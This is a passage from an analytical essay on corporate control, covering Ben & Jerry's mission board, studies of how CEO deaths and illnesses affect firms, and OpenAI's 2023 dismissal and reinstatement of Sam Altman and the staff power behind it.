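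The outcome fits the legal-form view better, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who relies on a mission board. The contract gave the directors enough standing to fight Unilever for years and obtain a settlement, but it gave the owner control over the chief executive, the budget and everything the contract did not mention, and these powers proved more useful. If the directors win their challenge to the eligibility rules, their protection against removal will look stronger.

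### Fried and Reiter's case against mission guardians

Fried and Reiter use Ben & Jerry's to argue against "self-appointed mission guardians", who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission that conflicts sharply with profit. They argue that such guardians may resist the pressure for profit too much, and not only too little, which is the usual criticism. A mission such as benefiting society is too open-ended for a firm to reward success at it, and investors cannot dismiss guardians who go wrong. The guardians may then harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they wanted, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

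They argue that the directors of Ben & Jerry's cost Unilever's investors a lot of money and also turned a licensee whose contract was about to expire into a permanent owner. They find only two other companies with such guardians, OpenAI and Anthropic, and count OpenAI's 2023 crisis as a second case of double trouble. They expect future companies to copy Anthropic, whose investors can remove its guardians by a supermajority vote.

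The evidence of harm to investors is weaker than it appears from the paper's largest number. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results then, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge. The news report they cite for the fall attributed it to rising commodity prices in its headline. They also mention Jope's departure, which their source's headline linked to a "debacle" involving the drugmaker GSK and to Peltz's arrival. New York's $111 million holding was less than 0.1% of a company worth about $150 billion, and selling shares to another investor takes no money from the company. The lawsuits and years of distraction did harm Unilever, but nobody has separated their effects from those of its other troubles.

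The claim that the directors defeated their own mission is stronger, because Zinger's position did improve. But Unilever made the transfer and the board sued to undo it, so one could equally conclude that the directors had too little power. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may have misjudged the limits of their authority, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. Either would be a failure of judgment, but a board with a real veto over the sale might have survived it.

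The two sides also disagree about what the mission was. Fried and Reiter read it narrowly. They cite the priorities listed in 2000, such as sustainability and philanthropy, and the articles of incorporation, which call the mission "nonpartisan". The directors reply that the company campaigned against Cold War military spending in 1988 and against Trump's policies in 2018, and that the licensing agreement required the board's consent before Ben & Jerry's products could launch in countries deemed to commit significant human rights abuses. That clause is good evidence that the parties expected the board to have some say over human rights abroad, though it concerned new launches and Zinger was already selling the products.

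A single company is weak evidence for a general rule, and the paper doesn't claim that such guardians always fail. Its sample is small partly because its definition excludes companies without outside investors, such as Patagonia and Bosch, and companies whose controlling bodies have missions that fit well with profit, such as Hershey and Novo Nordisk. Ben & Jerry's ran for two decades without an open breach, and its foundation received more than $68 million over 24 years. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

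Fried and Reiter classify the Ben and Jerry's directors as "fully insulated" from investors, yet Magnum replaced them by rewriting the bylaws. Fried and Reiter answer that the directors were challenging that move in court, and that everyone had treated the board as untouchable for more than four years while the damage was done. Their paper appeared in May 2026, before Castel's ruling made the board look even weaker.

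*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) draws nearly the opposite lesson from Ben and Jerry's. It argues that a wholly owned subsidiary with a social purpose is vulnerable because nothing checks its parent's power, and that the law should impose fiduciary-like duties on the parent. These duties would help only if someone other than the parent could enforce them, and Castel found no right of enforcement in the board's contract.

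## Deaths and illnesses of leaders: measuring how much one person matters

Leaders left Saatchi & Saatchi and Ben & Jerry's during fights over the companies, so nobody can tell how much of what followed was due to their departure. Most changes of leadership have this problem. A board that wants to buy other companies will look for a chief executive who has done it before, who will then appear to have caused any wave of acquisitions that follows. Boards also dismiss leaders when profits are falling, and profits may then recover for reasons unrelated to the successor.

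Economists have therefore looked for leaders who left for reasons unrelated to the business. For example, a chief executive may die in a car crash or of a heart attack when the board had no plans to replace them. If firms that suffer such a death then change more than similar firms that don't, the difference is probably due to the person. But this method compares the dead leader with a successor, so it only measures how hard the leader was to replace.

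Most of this research is about a firm's performance or the output of a dead person's colleagues. There is much less evidence about control, meaning who chooses the firm's direction. An effect on performance doesn't establish control, because a leader can greatly affect profits while carrying out a strategy that the board chose.

### Whether firms change direction when the leader changes

One way to look for a leader's influence on direction is to follow the same people from job to job. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) tracked slightly more than 500 top managers across about 600 large American firms between 1969 and 1999. Each manager had spent at least three years at each of two or more firms. For each kind of decision, they first estimated how much of the variation came from the firm, the year and changing circumstances such as cash flow. They then added the managers'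 identities and checked how much more of the variation this explained.

Including the managers' identities raised the share of variation explained by over four percentage points on average. The gain was about 11 points for acquisitions and 7 for dividends, but only 2 for debt. Differences between individual managers also looked large. The average firm made about 0.7 acquisitions a year. A manager at the 75th percentile raised that by 0.44, and one at the 25th percentile lowered it by 0.49.

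Bertrand and Schoar also checked whether policies had begun to shift before the manager arrived, and found that nearly all the change came afterwards. This makes it less likely that the managers had joined firms that were already changing. But a board that wants acquisitions may wait until it has hired the right person to carry them out, in which case the board chose the direction. Bertrand and Schoar acknowledged that firms do not pick executives at random and said they were not trying to estimate a causal effect.

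Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, found a more basic problem. They repeated the analysis and got generally weaker results. They then randomly assigned managers to firms where they had never worked, and the scrambled data gave results about as strong as the real data. One likely reason is that a firm's borrowing or spending drifts over several years, so any manager matched to a run of those years will seem to explain some of the drift. This method therefore can't show that managers have distinct styles, though they may.

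*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) separated departures that had outside causes, such as a death, from departures connected to the firm's own situation. Policies changed no more than usual after departures with outside causes, but the changes after other departures were abnormally large, and larger still where the board probably had more candidates to choose from. An earlier version of the paper covered 8,615 firms from 1990 to 2007. The researchers' summary of that version, posted by Small (2011) in *Managers Who Lack Style*, reported no significant abnormal changes in growth, investment, debt or profitability after deaths, health problems and, in some tests, ordinary retirements.

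These results favor the legal-form view because they suggest that a company changes course when its board decides to change leaders, and that the board has some idea of what the new leader will do. But the analysis included only 109 deaths, and company accounts are noisy enough to hide a real effect in a sample of that size.

In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026) assembled a larger sample of 449 chief executives of listed American companies who died in office between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them with no prior sign of ill health. They left out suicides, which a failing business might have helped to cause, and found no evidence that poor share returns preceded the sudden deaths. They compared each firm with others of similar size in the same industry, from the last financial year before the death to two years after it.

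Averages can hide changes that cancel out. If half the firms raise investment by five points after a death and half cut it by five, the average change is zero. Jenter and colleagues therefore measured how much the changes varied between firms. After sudden deaths, changes in dividends, cash holdings and sales growth varied significantly more than at the comparison firms. They found no significant difference for investment, research spending, debt or asset growth.

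This is weak evidence that individual leaders set a firm's direction. Cash and dividends may fall because profits have fallen, and sales growth depends on customers as much as on any decision. A small change after a death is also hard to interpret, because the dead leader may have had little say over policy, or the board may have picked a successor with the same views.

Financial accounts also reveal little about a company's mission. Ben & Jerry's decision to stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements would barely have changed any of these measures. An AI developer could abandon a promise about safety without changing its debt, dividends or even its research budget. The studies therefore cannot show who controls the kind of decision a mission guardian is supposed to protect.

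### Effects on performance

The evidence that leaders affect performance is much stronger. In the four trading days around a sudden death, share prices fell by an average of about 1% relative to the market, which could be chance. But a tenth of the companies lost at least 13%, and another tenth gained at least 11%. In an ordinary period of the same length, the matching figures were about 6% each way. The averages for particular groups also differed widely:

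| Group | Average change in share price relative to the market |
|---|---|
| Chief executives under 59 | −3.4% |
| Chief executives over 65 | +4.4% |
| Founders under 59 | −5.9% |
| Founders over 65 | +7.0% |
| Smallest third of companies | −6.7% |
| Largest third of companies | +1.6% (not statistically significant) |

Investors' first reactions were fairly accurate. Profitability later fell at the companies whose shares had done worst and rose at those whose shares had done best. Within three years, the failure rate was 14.2 percentage points higher in the worst third than in the best third, after subtracting the rates at similar companies. This difference narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

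The rise in share prices after older founders died suggests that boards don't reliably remove leaders. Shareholders apparently preferred the likely successor or thought the founder was overpaid, yet the founder had stayed in office until death. Jenter and colleagues call this a governance failure and suggest that founders and long-serving chief executives are often hard to remove. They also found that in 80 cases where the company had already announced the chief executive's illness, shares rose by about 2% on average when the chief executive left office.

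The key-people view predicts that boards will fail to use their right to dismiss a powerful leader, as seems to have happened here. But some of these founders may have been safe from dismissal because they held a large share of the votes, in which case legal form protected them. The published averages do not separate the two explanations.

When a leader falls ill, researchers can study that leader's contribution without comparing two different people. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) matched the records of 12,753 Danish firms with hospital data from 1996 to 2012. It compared each firm's results in years when its chief executive went into hospital with its results under the same person in healthy years. A ten-day stay reduced operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average level. Investment and asset growth also fell, and financial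 distress became more likely. When other senior managers went into hospital, the effect was about half as large.

A failing business might make its chief executive ill, so the researchers looked separately at conditions that doctors do not link to stress. An executive might also postpone treatment until business was slow, so they looked at the deadliest diseases, for which few people would delay treatment. The results held in both tests. Still, INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen taught, noted that these were mostly small and medium-sized companies. The fall in investment may also mean only that decisions waited for the chief executive's return. That would show that the firm needed somebody to decide, without showing that another person would have decided differently.

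The effects were large in family firms and in firms with no board. A board may therefore reduce key-person risk by spreading knowledge and authority. But Danish firms without boards also tend to be smaller, which could explain the pattern instead.

The largest estimates come from young companies. *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (Becker and Hvide, 2022) examines the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs in Norway. A death mainly reduced the chance of survival at smaller startups, and it reduced sales by about 60% at larger ones. Even the larger startups were small. In an earlier version of the research, the firms had two employees on average in their first year, and the biggest had no more than about 20.

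Any sudden change of leader could disrupt a business that small. To test this, Becker and Hvide compared the deaths of founders who ran their firms with the deaths of hired chief executives, and found that the founders' deaths had much stronger effects. According to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, the effect was weaker when the founder had invested but did not work at the firm.

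A founder's death can also change who owns the company. John Ilhan, founder of the Australian mobile phone chain Crazy John's, died suddenly in 2007. By 2008 his widow had sold her 75% stake to Vodafone, which announced within five years that it would close the stores. Becker and Hvide defined an entrepreneur as anyone who held at least 10% of a firm when it began, so some of the harm they measured may come from new owners as well as from the loss of the founder's abilities.

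Early employees, like founders, are hard for a startup to replace. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) used US government records to compare roughly 25,000 startups that lost a member of the original team with closely matched firms that did not. Losing a non-founder who had joined in the first year reduced revenue and employment by about 6%, and the gap was still there ten years later. Startups that lost someone hired in their second year recovered within two or three years.

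Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to the routines and unwritten knowledge that the first employees create and carry with them. However, they had to infer who the founders were from pay, by treating the three highest earners present at the start of a corporation as its founders. Some of the people they classed as early employees may therefore have been more senior than that label suggests.

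Replacing a founder can also help a startup, according to *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018). Startups backed by venture capital did worse after replacing a founder, but probably because investors tend to replace founders whose companies are already in trouble. To account for this, Ewens and Marx used changes in 14 American states' laws on non-compete agreements, contracts that stop employees from joining a rival. These changes were unrelated to any one startup but affected how many outside executives were available. On this comparison, replacing the founder improved performance.

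The two sets of findings are compatible. Death removes good and bad founders alike and leaves no time to find a successor, whereas investors can choose whom to replace and when. Their legal right to replace a founder can therefore be valuable even in the companies that depend most on their founders.

### Effects on colleagues' work

We can learn little from leaders' deaths about the researchers a technical company depends on. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studies what happened to the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. It follows 5,267 pairs of a star and a coauthor at an American medical school, and compares the coauthors with similar scientists whose star collaborators had not died.

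The coauthors' output of papers, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The fall was steeper among those who worked on topics closely related to the star's, which led Azoulay and colleagues to conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas. Output fell no more among coauthors of stars with strong connections to the main public funder, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that the stars had helped colleagues win grants or get published.

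A star scientist can also keep other ideas out of a field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined the fields of 452 life scientists who died at the height of their abilities in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* Collaborators published much less in those fields afterwards, while the number of papers by scientists who had never worked with the star rose by 8% on average. The newcomers' papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. This comes closer than most research on chief executives to showing that one person affects direction, because the star's death changed who worked on a subject. But the study concerns open academic fields, whereas newcomers to a company need somebody to hire them and approve their projects.

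For inventors, shared experience seems to matter as much as individual talent. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, combined tax and patent records for American inventors from 1996 to 2012. The sample included 4,714 premature deaths, according to an earlier draft. Eight years after a death, the inventor's co-inventors were earning 4% less, and their patents, weighted by citations from later patents, were down 15%.

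Disruption at the employer did not explain most of the loss, which was concentrated in close-knit teams where people had become more productive together over time. Rajan and Zingales made the same point about Maurice Saatchi's colleagues. A rival therefore has a reason to hire a whole team, because a member hired alone would lose some of that productivity.

### What carries over to a large AI developer

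The 60% fall in sales after a death at a Norwegian startup would be a poor forecast for a company with several thousand staff. In the American data, the large average losses occurred at small companies. In English public hospitals, which are large and complex, Janke, Propper and Sadun found little evidence that chief executives affected performance, although differences in pay suggested that employers thought some were better than others. Public hospitals have much less freedom than private companies to choose what they do, so this result may understate the influence of an AI developer's chief executive.

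Leaders may also matter more at an AI developer than at most companies of its size. Bennedsen and colleagues found significant effects in fast-growing settings and in industries with highly educated staff. In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos theorize that managers spend their limited attention on what they already understand, so in a complex business, small differences in expertise can lead two managers to run similar firms very differently. If they are right, the choice between two research leaders could shape an AI developer's work for years, even if both would produce similar profits.

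The effect of losing one researcher is easier to estimate. The average star in the medical study had 47 coauthors. Suppose a lab of 3,000 researchers loses such a person, and 47 close colleagues each produce 8% less as a result. Besides the star's own output, the lab loses about 3.8 people's work, or 0.13% of its total. This assumes everyone's work is equally valuable. If those 47 people are designing the lab's next model, the loss could be far more serious, though that would depend on what the rest of the lab already knew and could take over.

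Deaths are an imperfect guide to resignations. Someone who resigns can often hand over work first, which makes the loss easier to absorb, but can also join a competitor and persuade colleagues to follow. In Rajan and Zingales's example, the watchmaker would have kept the market if Pietro had died instead of leaving with Ram. Studies of deaths therefore leave out the exit threat, and probably understate the harm when a group leaves to compete, as the OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic did.

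## OpenAI in November 2023: a board's dismissal of its chief executive reversed in five days

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors owed no duty to investors, and no investor had the votes to remove them. Of the company's roughly 770 employees, 747 had threatened to leave for Microsoft by the end of November 20, and late the next day the board agreed to take Altman back. Unlike Maurice Saatchi's colleagues, who had to leave to hurt the company that dismissed him, these employees got what they wanted just by threatening to leave.

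### What the board controlled and what it lacked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit funded by donations. When these proved too small, its board created subsidiaries that could take investors' money. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) traced how the nonprofit kept control of them. Investors and employees held interests in a partnership, which owned most of an operating company. Microsoft owned the other 49%. The nonprofit controlled another company, which ran both businesses as the partnership's general partner and the operating company's manager.

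The contracts favored the charity too. Investors accepted a cap on their returns, which *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* puts at up to 100 times the money invested. They also signed an agreement that the partnership would be run for the nonprofit's charitable purposes, and OpenAI warned them that it might never make a profit. Unlike the directors of Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive.

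The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent and held no equity in the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

However, the board depended on other people for information and computing power. Toner later testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). The board resembled the uninformed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model, with formal authority over an agent who knew far more. Microsoft supplied the computing power, and Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed"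 if Microsoft cut it off.

### The five days

The complaints about Altman came from senior staff. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. By some accounts, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, gave him screenshots and other material, and he took a 52-page memo to the board. Field (2026) reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that on Thursday, November 16, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive.

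The board announced the decision on Friday in a statement on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2023). Its only stated reason was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and it gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman. They expected him to stay as an executive, but he resigned within hours. Three senior researchers then resigned too, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

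When the board dismissed Altman, investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell had told The Information that they expected the deal to collapse or the price to fall. That night the sale appeared safe again, as staff worked to bring Altman back.

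On Sunday, Altman returned to OpenAI's headquarters, but the directors refused to reinstate him and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft's lawyers were already drawing up papers for a new company, and that day Microsoft committed to hiring Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employee who wanted to join them.

Staff then wrote to the board. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported more than 500 signatures on Monday, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported 747 by the end of the day. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed, after publicly apologizing for his part in the dismissal.

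The signers wrote only that they "may choose to resign", but said they would act "imminently" unless the board met their demands, according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. They demanded that every director resign, that two new independent directors be appointed, and that Altman and Brockman return. They also accused the board of telling managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

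The Irish Times reported that the directors were prepared to find out whether staff would really quit. Investors were looking into legal action, though nobody specified what kind. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear also threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, November 21.

Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman came back too, but neither regained a seat on the board. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. The new board promised an independent review. In a message that OpenAI published on November 29, Altman told staff that the company had lost no employees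 or customers.

Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to carry out the review. OpenAI released a summary of the findings in March 2024. After reading more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people, the lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The board then gave Altman his seat back and elected three more directors.

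### What witnesses said in 2026

In spring 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, heard Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity they had founded together. Musk now runs a competing AI developer, and many witnesses had reputations or money to protect, but their testimony and the messages shown in court revealed much of what the board had left out in 2023.

McCauley cited resistance to oversight, lies and complaints from senior managers, and said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra. Murati's recorded testimony supported part of this. She said Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive, as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. But she said her own concerns were entirely about management.

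This evidence complicates WilmerHale's conclusion that safety was not the cause. Field listed OpenAI's safety processes among the subjects on which Altman had allegedly lied or left things out. A board that cares mostly about safety can dismiss an executive for dishonesty without believing that any particular product is dangerous, because it can't oversee safety if it can't trust what the executive tells it.

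Murati's conduct badly weakened the directors' position. Her complaints had helped persuade them to dismiss Altman, and they had chosen her as interim chief executive. But according to Toner, Murati would serve only if the board could "legitimize" the decision, and she never told her team about her own part in it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati also helped Altman that weekend, messaging him that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and that she hoped Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could help undo the decision to replace her with Shear.

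Nadella testified that he had no warning of the dismissal and never got a clear explanation for it. He called the board's handling of it "amateur city" (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). He denied demanding Altman's reinstatement (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*). He said his job offers were meant to stop staff from leaving for competitors or founding a new company.

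Whatever Nadella intended, the offers strengthened the staff's position. Toner, a director who opposed Altman, testified that they made the threat of a mass departure much more credible and "changed the calculus for us" on how best to serve the nonprofit's mission (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Her testimony is the most direct evidence of why the board gave way.

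### Why the threat to leave was credible

A threat to leave works only if people would plausibly carry it out. Microsoft could hire all of OpenAI's staff at once. The American Bazaar reported Nadella's estimate that hiring Altman, his team and many of the staff while matching their pay and shares would cost nearly $25 billion, and Atkins put the cost at up to $29 billion. Divided evenly among 770 people, $25 billion would be about $32 million each. Other companies were also recruiting, and the head of Salesforce publicly offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries.

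Microsoft could also give them something to work on, because it already ran OpenAI's computers and had rights to its technology. AI researchers who resign normally leave the model weights and computing power behind, so they may need years and a lot of money to catch up. A 2023 agreement had widened Microsoft's rights and allowed it to place 20 of its own engineers at OpenAI. Nadella testified that if OpenAI had imploded, Microsoft would still have had a position in the technology.

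Shares usually discourage employees from leaving, because a departure that damages the company also makes their own shares worth less. Shares also give employees a reason to fight any decision that threatens the share price. In November 2023 the dismissal put the share sale in doubt, which gave staff a strong reason to oppose it. Microsoft's offer to match what they already had then weakened their reason to stay. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sale was back on track once Altman returned.

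Each employee's decision also depended on what the others would do. A researcher who left alone would lose her colleagues and her shares, but if everyone else left, staying would mean working for an empty company. Suppose, for illustration, that staying is worth 100 − 100*x* to an employee if a fraction *x* of her colleagues leave. Staying is then worth 100 if nobody else leaves and nothing if everyone does.

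Suppose that, with no large employer waiting, leaving is worth 20 to an employee who goes alone and 80 if everyone goes, or 20 + 60*x*. Leaving and staying are then worth the same when *x* is one half, so she does better by leaving only if more than half of her colleagues go. Now suppose a large employer guarantees her 60 even if she comes alone, and colleagues who come too add up to 20 more. Leaving is then worth 60 + 20*x*, and the threshold falls to one third.

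| Share of colleagues who leave | Value of staying | Value of leaving without the offer | Value of leaving with the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| 25% | 75 | 35 | 65 |
| 40% | 60 | 44 | 68 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| 100% | 0 | 80 | 80 |

If she expects 40% of her colleagues to go, the offer changes her decision. Without it, staying is worth 60 to her and leaving is worth 44, so she stays. With it, leaving is worth 68, so she leaves. At OpenAI, 40% of the staff was about 308 people, so fewer than half of the 747 signers would have had to mean what they wrote.

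The dismissal may also have made staying less attractive even if everyone else stayed. If doubts about the share sale cut the value of staying in that case from 100 to 80, the threshold falls again, to one fifth.

In this example, the staff as a whole would still rather have everyone stay, at 100 or even at 80 plus a new share sale, than have everyone leave. The board is still in danger, because employees will all stay or all leave depending on what they expect the others to do. A public list of signatures can change that expectation, even though signing takes little effort and commits nobody to resign.

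The example ignores differences between employees. Some could easily have found work elsewhere, while others may have signed the letter because refusing was awkward. Nobody knows how many would have left, because the board reversed its decision first.

The directors had to consider the mission as well as the company. A director worried about dangerous AI might have accepted OpenAI's collapse if its work had stopped too, which may be what the remark about destroying the company meant. But Microsoft's offer made it likely that the same people would continue the same work at an ordinary profit-seeking company, where the nonprofit had no say. If the board had let the staff leave, it would have lost control of the work without making it much safer. Toner's testimony about the changed calculus is consistent with this reasoning, though she didn't state it explicitly.

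### Superstakeholders and amoral drift

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the crisis to revise an older theory about why companies give up their principles. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used "amoral drift" to mean the tendency of listed companies to shed social commitments over time. They argue that the pressure comes through shareholders, including those who care about more than money.

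Suppose a bidder plans to raise a company's profits by polluting, and offers a premium that would earn a small shareholder $100. She would give up $1,000 to prevent the pollution. But if her shares have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, refusing to sell prevents just 10 cents' worth of harm on average, so she sells. Other shareholders reason the same way, so the bidder wins. Directors who want to keep control therefore start polluting before any bidder appears. Many directors also believe, often wrongly, that the law requires them to maximize shareholder value.

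Hart and Zingales's remedies all move power away from ordinary shareholders. One is a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI had such a board, and its shareholders could not sell control.

The chapter argues that the pressure at OpenAI came instead from "superstakeholders", its term for indispensable staff and suppliers who hold large stakes in the company's future profits. AI developers create superstakeholders because they need scarce researchers and computing power before they have enough cash to pay for them, so they pay partly in shares. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in the year before a share sale that closed in February 2024.

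Salaried staff and lenders usually want a company to be stable, since they share the losses if it fails but gain little if it booms. According to the chapter, giving staff shares reverses that preference and makes them more willing to accept risky, profitable strategies. OpenAI's researchers also had little reason to fear layoffs, because so many other companies wanted to hire them.

This explains why the staff had power better than it explains their reasons for using it. Aprill and colleagues wrote that the protest might have meant more if the signers had not stood to gain financially. But someone with no shares could have signed because the board had dismissed a respected leader and refused to explain why. Financial interest and loyalty were both reasons to sign, so we can't tell from the signatures which mattered more. If WilmerHale was right that the dispute did not concern safety or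 the pace of development, the staff did not overturn a decision to put safety before profit. They did, however, remove most of the directors whose job was to make such decisions.

The chapter considers paying staff in shares whose number depends on safety results, typically over three years. But safety is hard to measure, and a board that had drifted from the mission could set easy targets, so the chapter suggests an outside referee. Some harms would also appear long after the three years, and few recruits would accept a much longer wait. Companies could instead pay staff in cash, borrowed through bonds that need not be repaid if the company meets social goals, or through cheap debt that converts into shares if it abandons its mission. AI development costs so much, however, that it would be hard to find enough lenders willing to accept those terms.

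Safety-linked shares might not have changed the outcome in 2023. They would also have lost most of their value if OpenAI had collapsed, so employees who held them would have wanted to end the crisis quickly. Paying employees only in cash would have removed that incentive, but also one of the usual reasons to stay.

### An empty right, or a good one poorly used

Some observers concluded that the nonprofit did not really control the company. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, wrote to California's attorney general that most of the board had apparently lost their seats for doing their job, which suggested that the nonprofit was the "subordinate partner". Aprill and colleagues had described the legal structure as carefully built, but they thought Altman seemed to have amassed so much power that he, rather than the board, was in charge.

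Microsoft's part in choosing new directors supports this reading. Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to Google and Amazon, according to GeekWire, and neither joined the board. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom he had suggested, joined in 2024. Microsoft had no legal right to choose directors. When questioned by a lawyer, Nadella said Microsoft could have done nothing if OpenAI had ignored its recommendations.

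The same answer supports the opposite reading, that the board's right was real and the directors used it badly. No court ordered them to take Altman back, and no shareholder vote removed them. Taylor testified that the outgoing board had technically appointed the new one. The directors also won concessions in return for agreeing to Altman's reinstatement. D'Angelo remained, although the staff had demanded that all the directors resign, and Altman spent more than three months under a board on which he had no vote. Microsoft proposed 13 or 14 possible directors, and OpenAI initially chose none of the ones Microsoft preferred, according to The American Bazaar.

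According to WilmerHale, the directors acted quickly, gave important partners no notice, didn't complete a full inquiry or let Altman answer their concerns, and failed to foresee that his dismissal would destabilize the company. A more careful board might have avoided these failings. WilmerHale was working for the board that replaced them, but the public record also shows many of the same problems. The directors published one sentence of explanation and chose a successor to Altman who would not defend their decision. Two days later they replaced her with an outsider, who soon demanded evidence too.

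Better preparation could have changed what employees expected their colleagues to do. In the threshold example, with Microsoft's offer in place, the board would have needed each employee to believe that at least two thirds of the staff would stay. A specific explanation, publicly supported by Murati and Sutskever, might have persuaded enough people before the letter began to circulate. Once both had signed the letter, the directors had lost the two senior colleagues who could best vouch for their reasons.

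However, preparation would not have given the board its own computing power or removed Microsoft's access to the technology. Warning Microsoft might have made it more sympathetic, or given it more time to prepare its offer. The directors' mistakes probably made the reversal faster and more complete, but even a careful board would have risked losing much of the company.

The outcome supports the key-people view more strongly than the Saatchi & Saatchi case did. There, the investors kept the founder out, and the group kept about nine tenths of its revenue. At OpenAI, the people who could leave got the dismissal reversed. The legal-form view still explains why they had to bargain with four directors who held no majority stake, and why Altman initially returned without his board seat.

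### Whether staff power can protect a mission

If staff can overrule a board, they might also be able to hold a company to its mission when its managers neglect it. The 2023 letter leaves this open, because the signers accused the board of undermining the mission while the directors believed they were defending it. Later events at OpenAI suggest that small groups have much less influence. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the company's preparations for highly capable AI, testified that she left in 2024 after learning that OpenAI would dissolve her team. She thought the mission would be difficult to achieve without such work, but she did not have support comparable to the 747 signatures on the 2023 letter.

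In July 2026, AI staff acted together on a much larger scale. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. By one early count, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed the statement, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by August 2. One signer was Pachocki, who had resigned on the first night of the 2023 crisis and was now OpenAI's chief scientist.

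The statement was far less confrontational than the 2023 letter. Its signers addressed a government instead of a board, made no threats and did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*), and OpenAI expressed agreement (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). The signers disagreed among themselves. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

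Still, the two documents address a similar coordination problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described growing agreement that development might have to slow, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. A company that does so falls behind its competitors, just as an employee who resigns alone loses her colleagues. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at another AI developer, wrote that he signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. The list of names at OpenAI in 2023 had done the same for people thinking of leaving.

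Staff power faces a harder test when employees ask their employer to give something up. In 2023, OpenAI's staff, its investors and Microsoft all wanted Altman back. Earlier in 2026, however, nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to take up an arrangement that Anthropic had refused, so the employees were opposing a possible source of revenue.

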